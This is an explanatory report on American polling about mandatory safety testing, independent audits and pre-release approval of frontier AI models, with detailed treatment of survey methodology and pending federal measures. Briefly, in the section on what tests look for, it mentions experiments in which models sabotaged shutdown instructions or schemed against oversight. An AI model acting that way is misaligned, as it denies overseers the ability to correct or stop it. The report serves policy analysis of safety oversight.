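# Public Polling on Mandatory Safety Testing and Independent Audits of AI Models

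## Safety testing of AI models and how polls measure support for it

Safety testing of an AI model means checking what the model can do and how it behaves, usually before release. Public debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No federal statute in the United States requires these companies to test their models. Since 2023, pollsters have asked people in the United States and several other countries whether the law should require such testing, and large majorities have said yes.

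Advocates often reduce that result to the claim that the public wants mandatory independent testing. Whether the polls support this claim depends partly on what respondents understood a test to be and what they thought would happen to a model that failed.

### What a test looks for

Evaluators concentrate on abilities that could kill many people or cripple infrastructure. To test for help with cyberattacks, they give the model a piece of software or a mock network and see whether it finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it. To test for help with biological weapons, they ask it practical questions that an amateur would get stuck on, or compare how far people get with and without the model. Loss of human control is harder to test for because it depends as much on a model's tendencies as on its abilities. Evaluators might give the model a goal in a simulated workplace, tell it that a shutdown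 is coming, and see whether it complies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey report from a US group that favours AI regulation, cites experiments in which models sabotaged shutdown instructions or schemed against oversight.

Worrying test results can change how a company releases a model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence. A test that finds no danger is weaker evidence than one that does, because evaluators may have missed the prompt or tool that brings out an ability. Passing a safety test therefore provides less assurance for an AI model than for a household appliance.

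Respondents may also understand "safety testing" more broadly than evaluators do. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports a May 2026 poll that asked about 11 kinds of harm, including harm to mental health, to privacy and to the elderly. Majorities of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for each. Someone who supports "safety testing" while thinking of teenagers using chatbots has not necessarily endorsed testing whether a model can help with bioweapons, but a pollster will count the answer the same way.

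### Testing, auditing, disclosure and approval

A safety test shows whether a model could do a given task under set conditions. A testing mandate is a law that requires AI companies to obtain such results. Without a mandate, testing depends on voluntary commitments.

An independent audit is a review by someone outside the company, before or after a model's release. The auditor may run new tests on the model or only compare the company's records with its promises. An audit may be called independent even if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

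Disclosure rules require a company to publish its safety plans or its results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on such rules, under which developers publish and carry out a safety framework. A safety framework is a written plan for handling severe risks. A company could obey a rule that requires only disclosure by publishing an alarming result and then releasing the model anyway.

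Under a pre-release approval rule, a model stays in the laboratory until an authority clears it, which is how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats new medicines. This is a much stronger requirement than a duty to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for frontier AI rules, pointed out that such a rule can be enforced only to the extent that the responsible federal office has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It also questioned the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, arguing that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier companies to examine.

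### US policy in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies. For months the Trump administration showed little interest in going further. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, officials had dismissed national security worries about AI and had engaged with the issue mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

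That spring the White House considered a formal government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that companies should release models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to the Institute for Family Studies. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was much weaker. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It also provides for classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights as part of a substantial new apparatus. But the order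 gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

In practice, the government soon went further than the text. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took two new models offline in June to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore one of them for a small group of users. On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new model only to customers the administration had approved. Officials finalised the framework for the 30-day reviews in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October,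 *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Polls that ask people to choose between voluntary and required review therefore draw a clearer distinction than federal policy does.

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a separate agreement that covers audits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, identify it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised tighter internal controls, third-party assessments and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the deal "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism behind it and noted that the president still opposed federal legislation.

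Later, on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before any audit takes place.

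U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill's requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

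*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that had emerged by early December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now leads without Obernolte's formal support. Each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

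| Measure | Who examines the models | Compulsory? | Can the government stop a release? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Federal agencies | No | Not under the order | Signed; framework finalised in August |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | No | No | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
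| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Yes; every advanced model needs approval | Bill, not law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but with no binding federal safety standards | Yes, for dangerous models | Bill, not law |

Even the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest, would delay most of its measures by 18 months. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

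### How to read a poll

A percentage in a poll describes a particular population. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveys likely voters, the people it expects to vote. Other pollsters survey registered voters or all adults. A sample of likely voters suits claims about electoral pressure, while a sample of all adults suits claims about "the public".

Polling likely voters instead of all adults could change the results, because likely voters tend to be older, but the direction is hard to predict. In AIPI's survey of June 2026, half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of adults from the same summer, found the opposite pattern: 74% of those aged 18 to 29 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI,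 compared with 68% overall. The questions differ and the age groups are small, but a sample of likely voters does not necessarily exaggerate support for regulation.

Pollsters also differ in how they find respondents. AIPI uses opt-in panels, which consist of people who signed up to take online surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center uses a probability panel, which recruits members at random so that almost everyone has some known chance of being invited. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast (AIPI finished its fieldwork in two days, Annenberg in about a month), but the people who join them may differ from those who don't. One likely difference that matters for this topic is familiarity with technology. About a fifth of Annenberg's respondents had not used AI in the previous month, and 54% of that group expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users. If opt-in panels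 attract people who are keen on technology, they will include too few of these non-users and understate public worry.

Pollsters correct for known imbalances by weighting. Suppose people without a university degree make up 60% of a population but only 20 of the 100 people in a sample. The pollster counts each of those 20 as three people and each of the other 80 as half a person, and the sample now matches the population on education. The correction has a price, because a few people now carry most of the result and their quirks carry it too. Statisticians measure the price as the design effect, which they can estimate from the weights:

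design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) ÷ (sum of weights)²

In this example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 20 × 9 + 80 × 0.25 = 200, so the design effect is 100 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2. The 100 interviews are only as precise as 50 from a simple random sample, which makes the "effective" sample size 50. Weighting also cannot correct a difference between the sample and the population that the pollster did not weight for. AIPI gives less weight to people who failed attention checks and weights by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, but not by use of AI.

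The margin of error expresses how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample at the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is at its widest when opinion splits evenly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

A simple random sample of 1,007 respondents, the size of AIPI's poll, would have a margin of error of 3.09 percentage points, but AIPI reports 4.2. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so the two figures imply a design effect of (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 545. The same calculation works for other polls, including Quinnipiac University's from late September 2026, described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

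| Poll | Population | Respondents | Margin if simple random sample | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | Likely voters | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.85 (implied) | about 545 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Adults | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.48 | 1.67 (reported) | about 790 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | 1,202 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.53 (implied) | about 785 |

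The margins of error hardly matter for the headline results. AIPI found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against, and sampling error could not plausibly turn that majority into a minority. The margins do matter for subgroups such as the roughly 339 Republicans in AIPI's sample, for whom the margin is about 7 points if the same design effect applies. A gap between them and a similar number of Democrats would have to be about 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The widest partisan gap in the survey, over export controls, is 11 points. The small differences that AIPI reports between the parties on testing are therefore consistent with either real agreement or a modest divide that a sample of this size could not detect.

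The margin of error also doesn't cover everything that can make a poll inaccurate. The formula assumes random selection, but AIPI uses an opt-in panel, so its 4.2-point margin is accurate only if weighting has made the panel behave like a random sample. In 2023, AIPI commissioned the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were very similar. This is some evidence that AIPI's panel supplier is reliable, but weaker evidence that opt-in panels are reliable in general, since YouGov's panel is also opt-in. Badly worded questions will also produce misleading results, even with a perfect sample.

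### Who runs the polls

Sponsors decide what to ask and which results to put in the headline, so it helps to know where they stand.

- AIPI favours AI regulation, writes its own questionnaires and has polled on testing since 2023.
- The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, wants safety evaluations to cover harm to children and families, and its polling has stressed voters' opposition to blocking state AI laws. YouGov ran its May 2026 poll.
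- Quinnipiac University and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, are academic pollsters and do not campaign for or against testing bills.
- The Pew Research Center and Gallup take no side on legislation either, though Gallup has done some of its AI polling with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping the United States ahead of China in technology.
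- Business groups have sponsored fewer polls on testing. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned one while it was fighting SB 1047, a state AI safety bill of 2024.

Most of the sponsored polling comes from organisations that want more oversight. Their results can still be accurate, and academic polls provide a check on them, but academic polls have included fewer questions specifically about testing.

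### The argument from the polls

Advocates of a testing mandate draw on these surveys for an argument that goes roughly as follows.

1. Public support for required testing is high, and it has lasted.
2. Support survives when people hear about the costs, such as slower development or an advantage for China.
3. People know whom they want to do the testing.
4. The answers reflect real opinions. They are not non-attitudes, which people with no prior view make up on the spot because a pollster has asked.
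5. The issue counts in politics: enough people care about it for it to affect how they vote or what their representatives do.
6. So lawmakers have a mandate to require independent testing.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If it is false, the evidence for the first three shows only how people react to certain phrases. The word "independent" belongs in the conclusion only if the third premise is true. If the fifth is false, lawmakers could still have the public's permission to act, but not much pressure to do so.

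People who want companies to test their models may not want a federal official to decide which models the public can use, so majority support for the FRONTIER Act's audits would not necessarily mean majority support for the MONITOR Act's licences.

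## Support for required testing, voluntary testing and government approval

In 2026 polls, support for AI testing rules mostly did not shrink as the rules got stricter, which suggests that Americans do not dislike heavy regulation of AI. In AIPI's June survey of likely voters, the voluntary government testing already in place was the mildest option, and it drew less support than any of the stricter testing rules.

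### Voluntary and required testing

According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 59% of voters supported the current government testing and 23% opposed it. Support was higher for a bill in Congress that would make companies test their most powerful systems before release, with 71% in favor and 13% against. Voters read an argument on each side in both cases, so the arguments alone don't explain the difference. The government's role might explain it, because in the first question federal experts examine the models, while the bill would require companies "to conduct safety tests", which they could presumably do themselves. The difference was largest among Democrats, who had little reason to trust the Trump administration's experts; 56% of them supported the current testing and 72% supported the bill.

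The bill in AIPI's question would make testing mandatory but is otherwise modest. It does not specify an outside tester and, like a rule that requires only disclosure, would not necessarily stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests.

AIPI also asked voters to choose between two kinds of government review. One would let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing before release, and the other would require them to submit those models for a safety review. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%, with 14% unsure. Support was six points lower than for the bill and opposition was nine points higher, probably because sceptics could choose voluntary review and still feel that someone would check the models, while opposing the bill only meant rejecting a safety requirement.

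Most Republicans favored mandatory testing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), although one might expect them to resist a mandate. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May, with a margin of error of 4 points. The sponsor is an advocacy group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. Of the three approaches offered, 71% chose independent security testing required by law for the most advanced systems, 17% chose voluntary testing by companies, and 12% chose no testing standards of either kind. The first option went further than AIPI's bill because it specified independent testing.

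The most lopsided result came from a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on 7 May. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. The poll was taken four weeks before Trump signed the weaker, voluntary order, so it doesn't measure approval of that order.

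### Outside review and the power to block a release

Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults on 18–19 June on its own behalf. It recruits its panel partly by random mailing and text messaging and partly through online advertising, so the panel falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported having independent third-party evaluators review those systems before deployment.

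Two other polls found similar support for outside checks. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll, 85% of Republicans supported independent audits to verify that systems are secure. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no stake in any testing bill, reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 86% of adults supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards and 9% opposed it.

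Verasight then asked whether the federal government should be able to stop the release of any AI system "found to pose a risk". Support fell to 80%, and strong support fell from 53% for independent review to 45%. Because the same people answered both questions, the totals imply that at least 69% of adults supported both measures and that between 9% and 20% supported the review but not the blocking power.

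Republicans were just as willing to let the government step in. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them whether the government should be able to delay a new system's release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat in it, until the risks were addressed. Among them, 81% said yes and 8% said no.

So most people who want testing also want someone to be able to act on a bad result. But in both questions, the government could act only after someone had found a danger. The MONITOR Act's pre-release approval rule would also hold back models in which nobody had found anything wrong.

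### Proof of safety and drug-style approval

The poll questions that come closest to such a rule put the burden of proof on the company. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them. In response, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Taken literally, this requirement is far stricter than a duty to test, because passing a test does not prove that a system is safe. It also covers every AI system, not only frontier models. It seems unlikely that three quarters of adults wanted it to apply to low-risk products such as spelling checkers.

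*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. After reading short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, 73% of respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and about the same share wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". In June 2026, AIPI asked voters to choose between a review process similar to the one for new drugs and an approach that relied mostly on companies' own tests. Voters preferred the drug-style process by 68% to 20%.

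The FDA requires manufacturers to test their medicines and also decides whether they may sell them. Someone who likes the idea of regulating AI the same way may have only the testing requirement in mind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to distinguish support for required testing from support for government approval, but did not fully succeed. Half of the Republicans it polled chose a requirement that models go through a safety review like the FDA's, 41% chose the statement that the government "must approve AI systems as safe and secure" before release, and 9% chose neither. The two options are hard to tell apart because the FDA's review is itself an approval process.

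The answers also conflict with what the same people said two questions earlier, when 29% preferred voluntary testing or none at all. Only 9% now rejected both kinds of compulsory government review, so at least 20% of the Republicans sampled had passed over a legal duty to test and then endorsed something at least as strict. They may have objected to something in the earlier question, or just picked the most sensible-looking option from each list.

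Answers to two more AIPI questions suggest that support for the strictest policies depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The questions described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Many evidently accept a ban only when they aren't offered rules instead. Drug-style approval might also lose support if a pollster set it against required testing plus a power to block dangerous models, but none of these surveys offered that choice. Their results suggest that the public barely distinguishes between a duty to test and a power to stop a model found to be dangerous. Nobody has measured public support for licensing every advanced model.

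### Adjusting for "not sure"

Much of the spread in headline support, from 59% to 89%, comes from the answer options, so these figures alone don't show that independent review is much more popular than a simple testing requirement. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) offered only strongly support, support, oppose and strongly oppose. AIPI also let respondents answer "not sure", and 16% did so on the testing bill.

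To put the two on the same footing, one can leave out AIPI's unsure respondents and work out support among those who took a side:

71 ÷ (71 + 13) = 71 ÷ 84 ≈ 85%

Verasight's 89% support for independent review is 18 points above AIPI's raw figure but only about 4 points above its adjusted one.

The adjustment also assumes that the unsure voters would have divided in the same proportions as the other voters. If they had split evenly, AIPI's figure would have risen to 79%, closing less than half the gap. If all of them had said yes, it would have reached 87%, still short of Verasight's figure, so the answer options can explain most of the gap but not quite all of it.

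Many of Verasight's own respondents expressed uncertainty when given the option, with 35% not sure whether the government or AI companies should generally have the final say in a safety dispute and 33% unable to judge the motives behind the industry's proposals for regulation. These questions are harder than whether to support independent review, but some of the 89% would probably have chosen "not sure" if it had been offered.

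The table applies the same adjustment to the main questions. Demands become broadly stricter from top to bottom.

| Proposal | Poll | For | Against | Unsure or neutral | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing by agreement with companies | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |
| Companies must disclose test results | Verasight | 89% | 11% | Not offered | 89% |
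| Companies must test before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Law must require independent testing (Republicans only) | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 71% | 29% | Not offered | 71% |
| Independent review before deployment | Verasight | 89% | 11% | Not offered | 89% |
| White House vetting | Institute for Family Studies | 82% | 4% | 14% | 95% |
| Required over voluntary government review | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
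| Government may delay a seriously dangerous model (Republicans only) | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 81% | 8% | 10% | 91% |
| Government may block a model found to pose a risk | Verasight | 80% | 19% | Not offered | 80% |
| Companies must prove systems safe (October 2025) | Demand Progress | 76% | 12% | 12% | 86% |

The apparent gap between two results for Republicans nearly disappears when respondents who didn't choose an option are excluded. In AIPI's poll, 62% of Republicans preferred required review and 24% preferred voluntary review, so 72% of those who chose preferred required review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which didn't offer an "unsure" option, found that 71% of Republicans favoured required testing.

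The 95% figure for White House vetting deserves the least weight because it leaves out people who gave a neutral answer. Neutrality is a real opinion and differs from being unsure, since a person can understand a proposal and not mind either way.

### Younger voters

Almost all of the remaining gap between AIPI and Verasight is among younger respondents. In the AI Policy Institute's (2026) crosstabs, 46% of voters under 35 supported the testing bill and 32% opposed it, compared with 83% and 4% of voters aged 65 and over. Among the under-35s, 50% preferred required government review and 28% preferred voluntary review, while 74% of the oldest group preferred required review. Younger voters lean towards regulation, but AIPI's statement that the same majority prefers binding oversight across age groups does not hold for its own testing bill.

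| Age group (AIPI / Verasight) | AIPI: testing bill, among those who took a side | Verasight: independent review |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 / 18–29 | 59% | 84% |
| 35–49 / 30–49 | 88% | 86% |
| 50–64 | 85% | 91% |
| 65 and over | 95% | 94% |

The two surveys differ by no more than six points among respondents aged 35 and over, but by 25 points among the youngest. If AIPI's under-35s had answered as Verasight's under-30s did, AIPI's adjusted figure for all voters would have been 89%, the same as Verasight's. The match is partly coincidence, because the questions and age bands differ.

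The surveys differ on young people's views by more than sampling error can explain, even though AIPI interviewed only 215 people under 35 and its figures for them have a margin of about 9 points. Careless answering, a common worry with opt-in panels, could explain part of the difference. But random answers would have lowered support on every question, and 74% of the same group in AIPI's survey wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. They also preferred mandatory guardrails to no regulation by 75% to 8%. Those two questions included no argument against the safety measure, while the question about the testing bill warned of slower innovation and too much government control. The question about a formal review process, which the under-35s supported by only 44% to 35%, also included an opposing argument. Younger voters may find such arguments more persuasive than older voters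 do. To test this, AIPI would need to give the arguments to a random half of its sample.

Other polls find young people somewhat less keen on regulation, but by a much smaller margin. In May 2026 Fox News found that 69% of voters under 30 considered regulating AI urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. In the Institute for Family Studies' poll, support for safety evaluations was at least 79% in every age group, according to The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*. In the Annenberg survey, by contrast, young adults were the most likely to say that the government had done too little. A gap of 10 to 15 points between the youngest and oldest adults seems a safer estimate than the 37 points AIPI found.

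### Party differences and the White House label

Support varied less by party than by age. In AIPI's survey, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported the testing bill, as did 69% of independents. When voters had to choose how far the government should go, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required review. The gap was wider by 2024 presidential vote, with 71% of Kamala Harris voters and 59% of Donald Trump voters choosing it.

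The AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences as negligible, and its report gives the largest as 11 points, over export controls, but its crosstabs show wider gaps. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose drug-style review over light-touch oversight, and 17 points more likely to prefer the temporary ban to no regulation. These gaps suggest that agreement between the parties on testing weakens as the government's role grows, though they are modest by the standards of American politics, and majorities of both parties chose the stricter option both times.

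The Institute for Family Studies' result looks odd by comparison, because Trump voters were more supportive than Harris voters. Among Trump voters, 90% supported vetting and 3% opposed it, against 79% and 5% of Harris voters. The likely reason is a partisan cue, a name or label that shows which side a proposal comes from. The institute presented vetting as a White House policy and predicted that this would put off some Harris voters. When a later pair of questions asked about evaluating AI for national security and for family well-being without mentioning the White House, Trump and Harris voters were equally supportive.

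This fits the prediction, but the later questions also named particular harms, so the label was not the only change. It is also unclear which voters the label affected, and it may have raised support among Trump voters as much as it lowered support among Harris voters.

AIPI's results show no such effect. When it told voters that "some White House officials" were considering a formal review process, 64% of Trump voters and 68% of Harris voters supported the idea. The testing bill, which AIPI linked to Congress, had the support of 71% of Trump voters and 74% of Harris voters. The gap between the two groups was about the same for both questions, although a mention of unnamed officials is a weaker cue than a presidential policy.

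Americans for Responsible Innovation used the president's name much more. It told Republicans that President Trump was considering a plan for national security testing, and 77% supported it. In the group's press release, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, Rocco presented the findings as showing that Republican voters agreed with Trump's statements. The same poll did not link third-party audits to Trump, and 85% of Republicans still supported them.

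The clearest evidence of how much a politician's name changes support for an AI policy comes from a question that wasn't about testing. Verasight described a proposal to transfer 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund. It told a random half of its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without. The margin of error on that difference is about five points, so the effect of naming even one of the country's best-known left-wing politicians was barely distinguishable from chance.

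Strong feelings about Trump could have had a much larger effect on support for vetting. Only 5% of Democrats in AIPI's survey approved of his performance as president, so Harris voters' support would have been far below 79% if they had treated the vetting question as a verdict on him. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports from a September poll of 2,140 adults that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, while similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

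The phrase "the White House's approach" to AI safety has also changed its meaning since May, and a pollster who used it today would be asking voters about nearly the opposite policy. Claims Journal reported that the September accord left the industry to police itself. In May, 82% of the Republicans in Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll had agreed that companies developing powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves".

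### The harms people want tested

The Institute for Family Studies asked voters what the tests should cover, and 88% wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for their effect on children and families. The institute considers the result on children more telling because experts and officials talk mostly about national security, so voters are less likely to have got the idea of testing for effects on children from them.

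Respondents could support each additional kind of test without ranking the harms or accepting a longer wait, so the results show that voters would welcome tests for harm to children, but not how much they would give up to get them. Verasight's figures on worry also varied little from one harm to another. 51% of adults were very concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, 48% about biological or chemical weapons, 47% about job losses and 46% about systems that humans can no longer control.

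Pre-release tests suit some of these worries much better than others. Evaluators can check in a laboratory whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how many jobs it will eliminate, and its effect on a child may emerge only after months of use. To address harms of that sort, the safeguards voters are asking for would have to include monitoring after release, which a law limited to pre-deployment testing would not provide.

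## Changes in support from 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the Monmouth University Poll (2023) found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI the way the FDA regulates drugs, and 41% opposed it. The poll used a random sample of 805 adults, interviewed by telephone. In June 2026, 68% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey chose a drug-style review process. Support among Republicans seems to have nearly doubled, from 36% to 64%.

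These figures provide very little evidence about whether anyone changed their mind. Monmouth asked about regulating "the use of artificial intelligence" in general, and its interviewers recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it. AIPI asked only about the most advanced models, included a "not sure" option and had people choose between review and light-touch oversight. Someone who dislikes new federal agencies could easily have said no to Monmouth and still chosen review in the AIPI poll.

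### Why only repeated questions show a trend

These polls don't reliably show how much support changed, because each pollster described a different agency. In September 2023, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, asked 1,006 adults about having a federal agency regulate AI, without the earlier poll's comparison to the FDA, and 62% were in favour. In February 2024, 74% of registered voters told the Program for Public Consultation, a polling centre at the University of Maryland, that they favoured a new federal agency for AI, but they had first read a briefing and arguments on both sides. Across the three polls, measured support rose by 19 points in 13 months, and Republican support rose from 36% to 54% to 68%.

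Another poll from 2023 shows how much wording alone can change the results. AIPI's first survey, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, offered a choice between regulation by a federal agency and self-regulation by technology companies. In that survey, 56% favoured federal regulation, almost the same as in Monmouth's poll, but only 14% were against it. Among people who took a side, support was 80% in AIPI's poll and 57% in Monmouth's. This 23-point gap between two polls from the same year is larger than any change over time in the repeated questions below.

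To measure a change, a pollster has to hold everything else constant. The question needs the same words and the same answer options. It should also come after the same earlier questions, because a respondent who has just answered three questions about bioweapons may think differently about testing. And the pollster has to draw the sample from the same population in the same way. If all that is in place, the remaining question is whether the change is larger than chance would produce. Both polls have sampling error, so the margin on the change is wider than the margin on either poll:

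margin on a change = √(margin₁² + margin₂²)

If two polls each have a margin of error of 3.5 points, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 5 points. A 4-point rise would therefore not be good evidence that opinion had moved, even though it is larger than either poll's own margin.

Monmouth's 2023 survey repeated some questions from 2015, though its question about an agency was new. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023, which is more than sampling error can explain. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good to society barely changed, from 42% to 41%. A clear rise in one worry about AI therefore does not necessarily come with a change in related opinions, let alone in support for a particular law.

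### The University of Maryland surveys

The best evidence on testing comes from the Program for Public Consultation, because it put the same proposals to two samples about 17 months apart. Its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* covered 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, and its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* covered 1,202 adults in July and August 2025.

Respondents first read a briefing on what AI can do, its benefits and the concerns about it. They then read the proposal and ten arguments, alternating between for and against, and rated how convincing each argument was. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material. Finally, respondents rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured or opposed it. Fewer than 1% gave no answer. The two surveys used the same text apart from small updates, such as adding Gemini, Grok and Claude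 to the examples of AI programs.

The proposal covered AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people's lives, such as those that banks use to approve loans, employers use to choose whom to hire, and health insurers use to decide which treatments to cover. Tests would check whether a program followed regulations and best practices, protected data, resisted hacking and avoided unintended bias. None of this is specific to frontier models. The rule would cover a bank's simple loan-scoring software, and the tests would not check whether a model helps with bioweapons or tends to resist shutdown. The survey therefore tracks support for testing AI in general better than it tracks support for the bills now before Congress.

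In another respect, the proposal was stricter than a testing mandate because a program that failed "would not be approved for general use". The government or an independent third party it had verified would run the tests. A second proposal would let the government audit programs already in use, or hire third parties to do so, and require companies to fix any problems.

Overall support hardly changed on either proposal. The parties, however, moved in opposite directions.

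| Proposal and group | February 2024 | July–August 2025 | Change (points) | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test before use** | 81% | 79% | −2 | 2.8 |
| Republicans | 76% | 84% | +8 | 4.0 |
| Democrats | 88% | 81% | −7 | 4.0 |
| Independents | 71% | 63% | −8 | 8.5 |
| **Audits of programs in use** | 77% | 78% | +1 | 2.9 |
| Republicans | 74% | 82% | +8 | 4.2 |
| Democrats | 82% | 78% | −4 | 4.4 |
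| Independents | 73% | 65% | −8 | 8.4 |

The program did not print the number of respondents in each party, which the margins depend on. But each national figure is an average of the party figures, weighted by party size, so one can work backwards from several questions at once. This gives roughly 1,560 Republicans, 1,580 Democrats and 470 independents in 2024, and 520, 490 and 190 in 2025. The program's reported margins imply design effects of about 1.2 and 1.1. For Republicans on testing, the calculation is:

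1.96 × √(1.2 × 0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 1,560 + 1.1 × 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 520) ≈ 4.0 points

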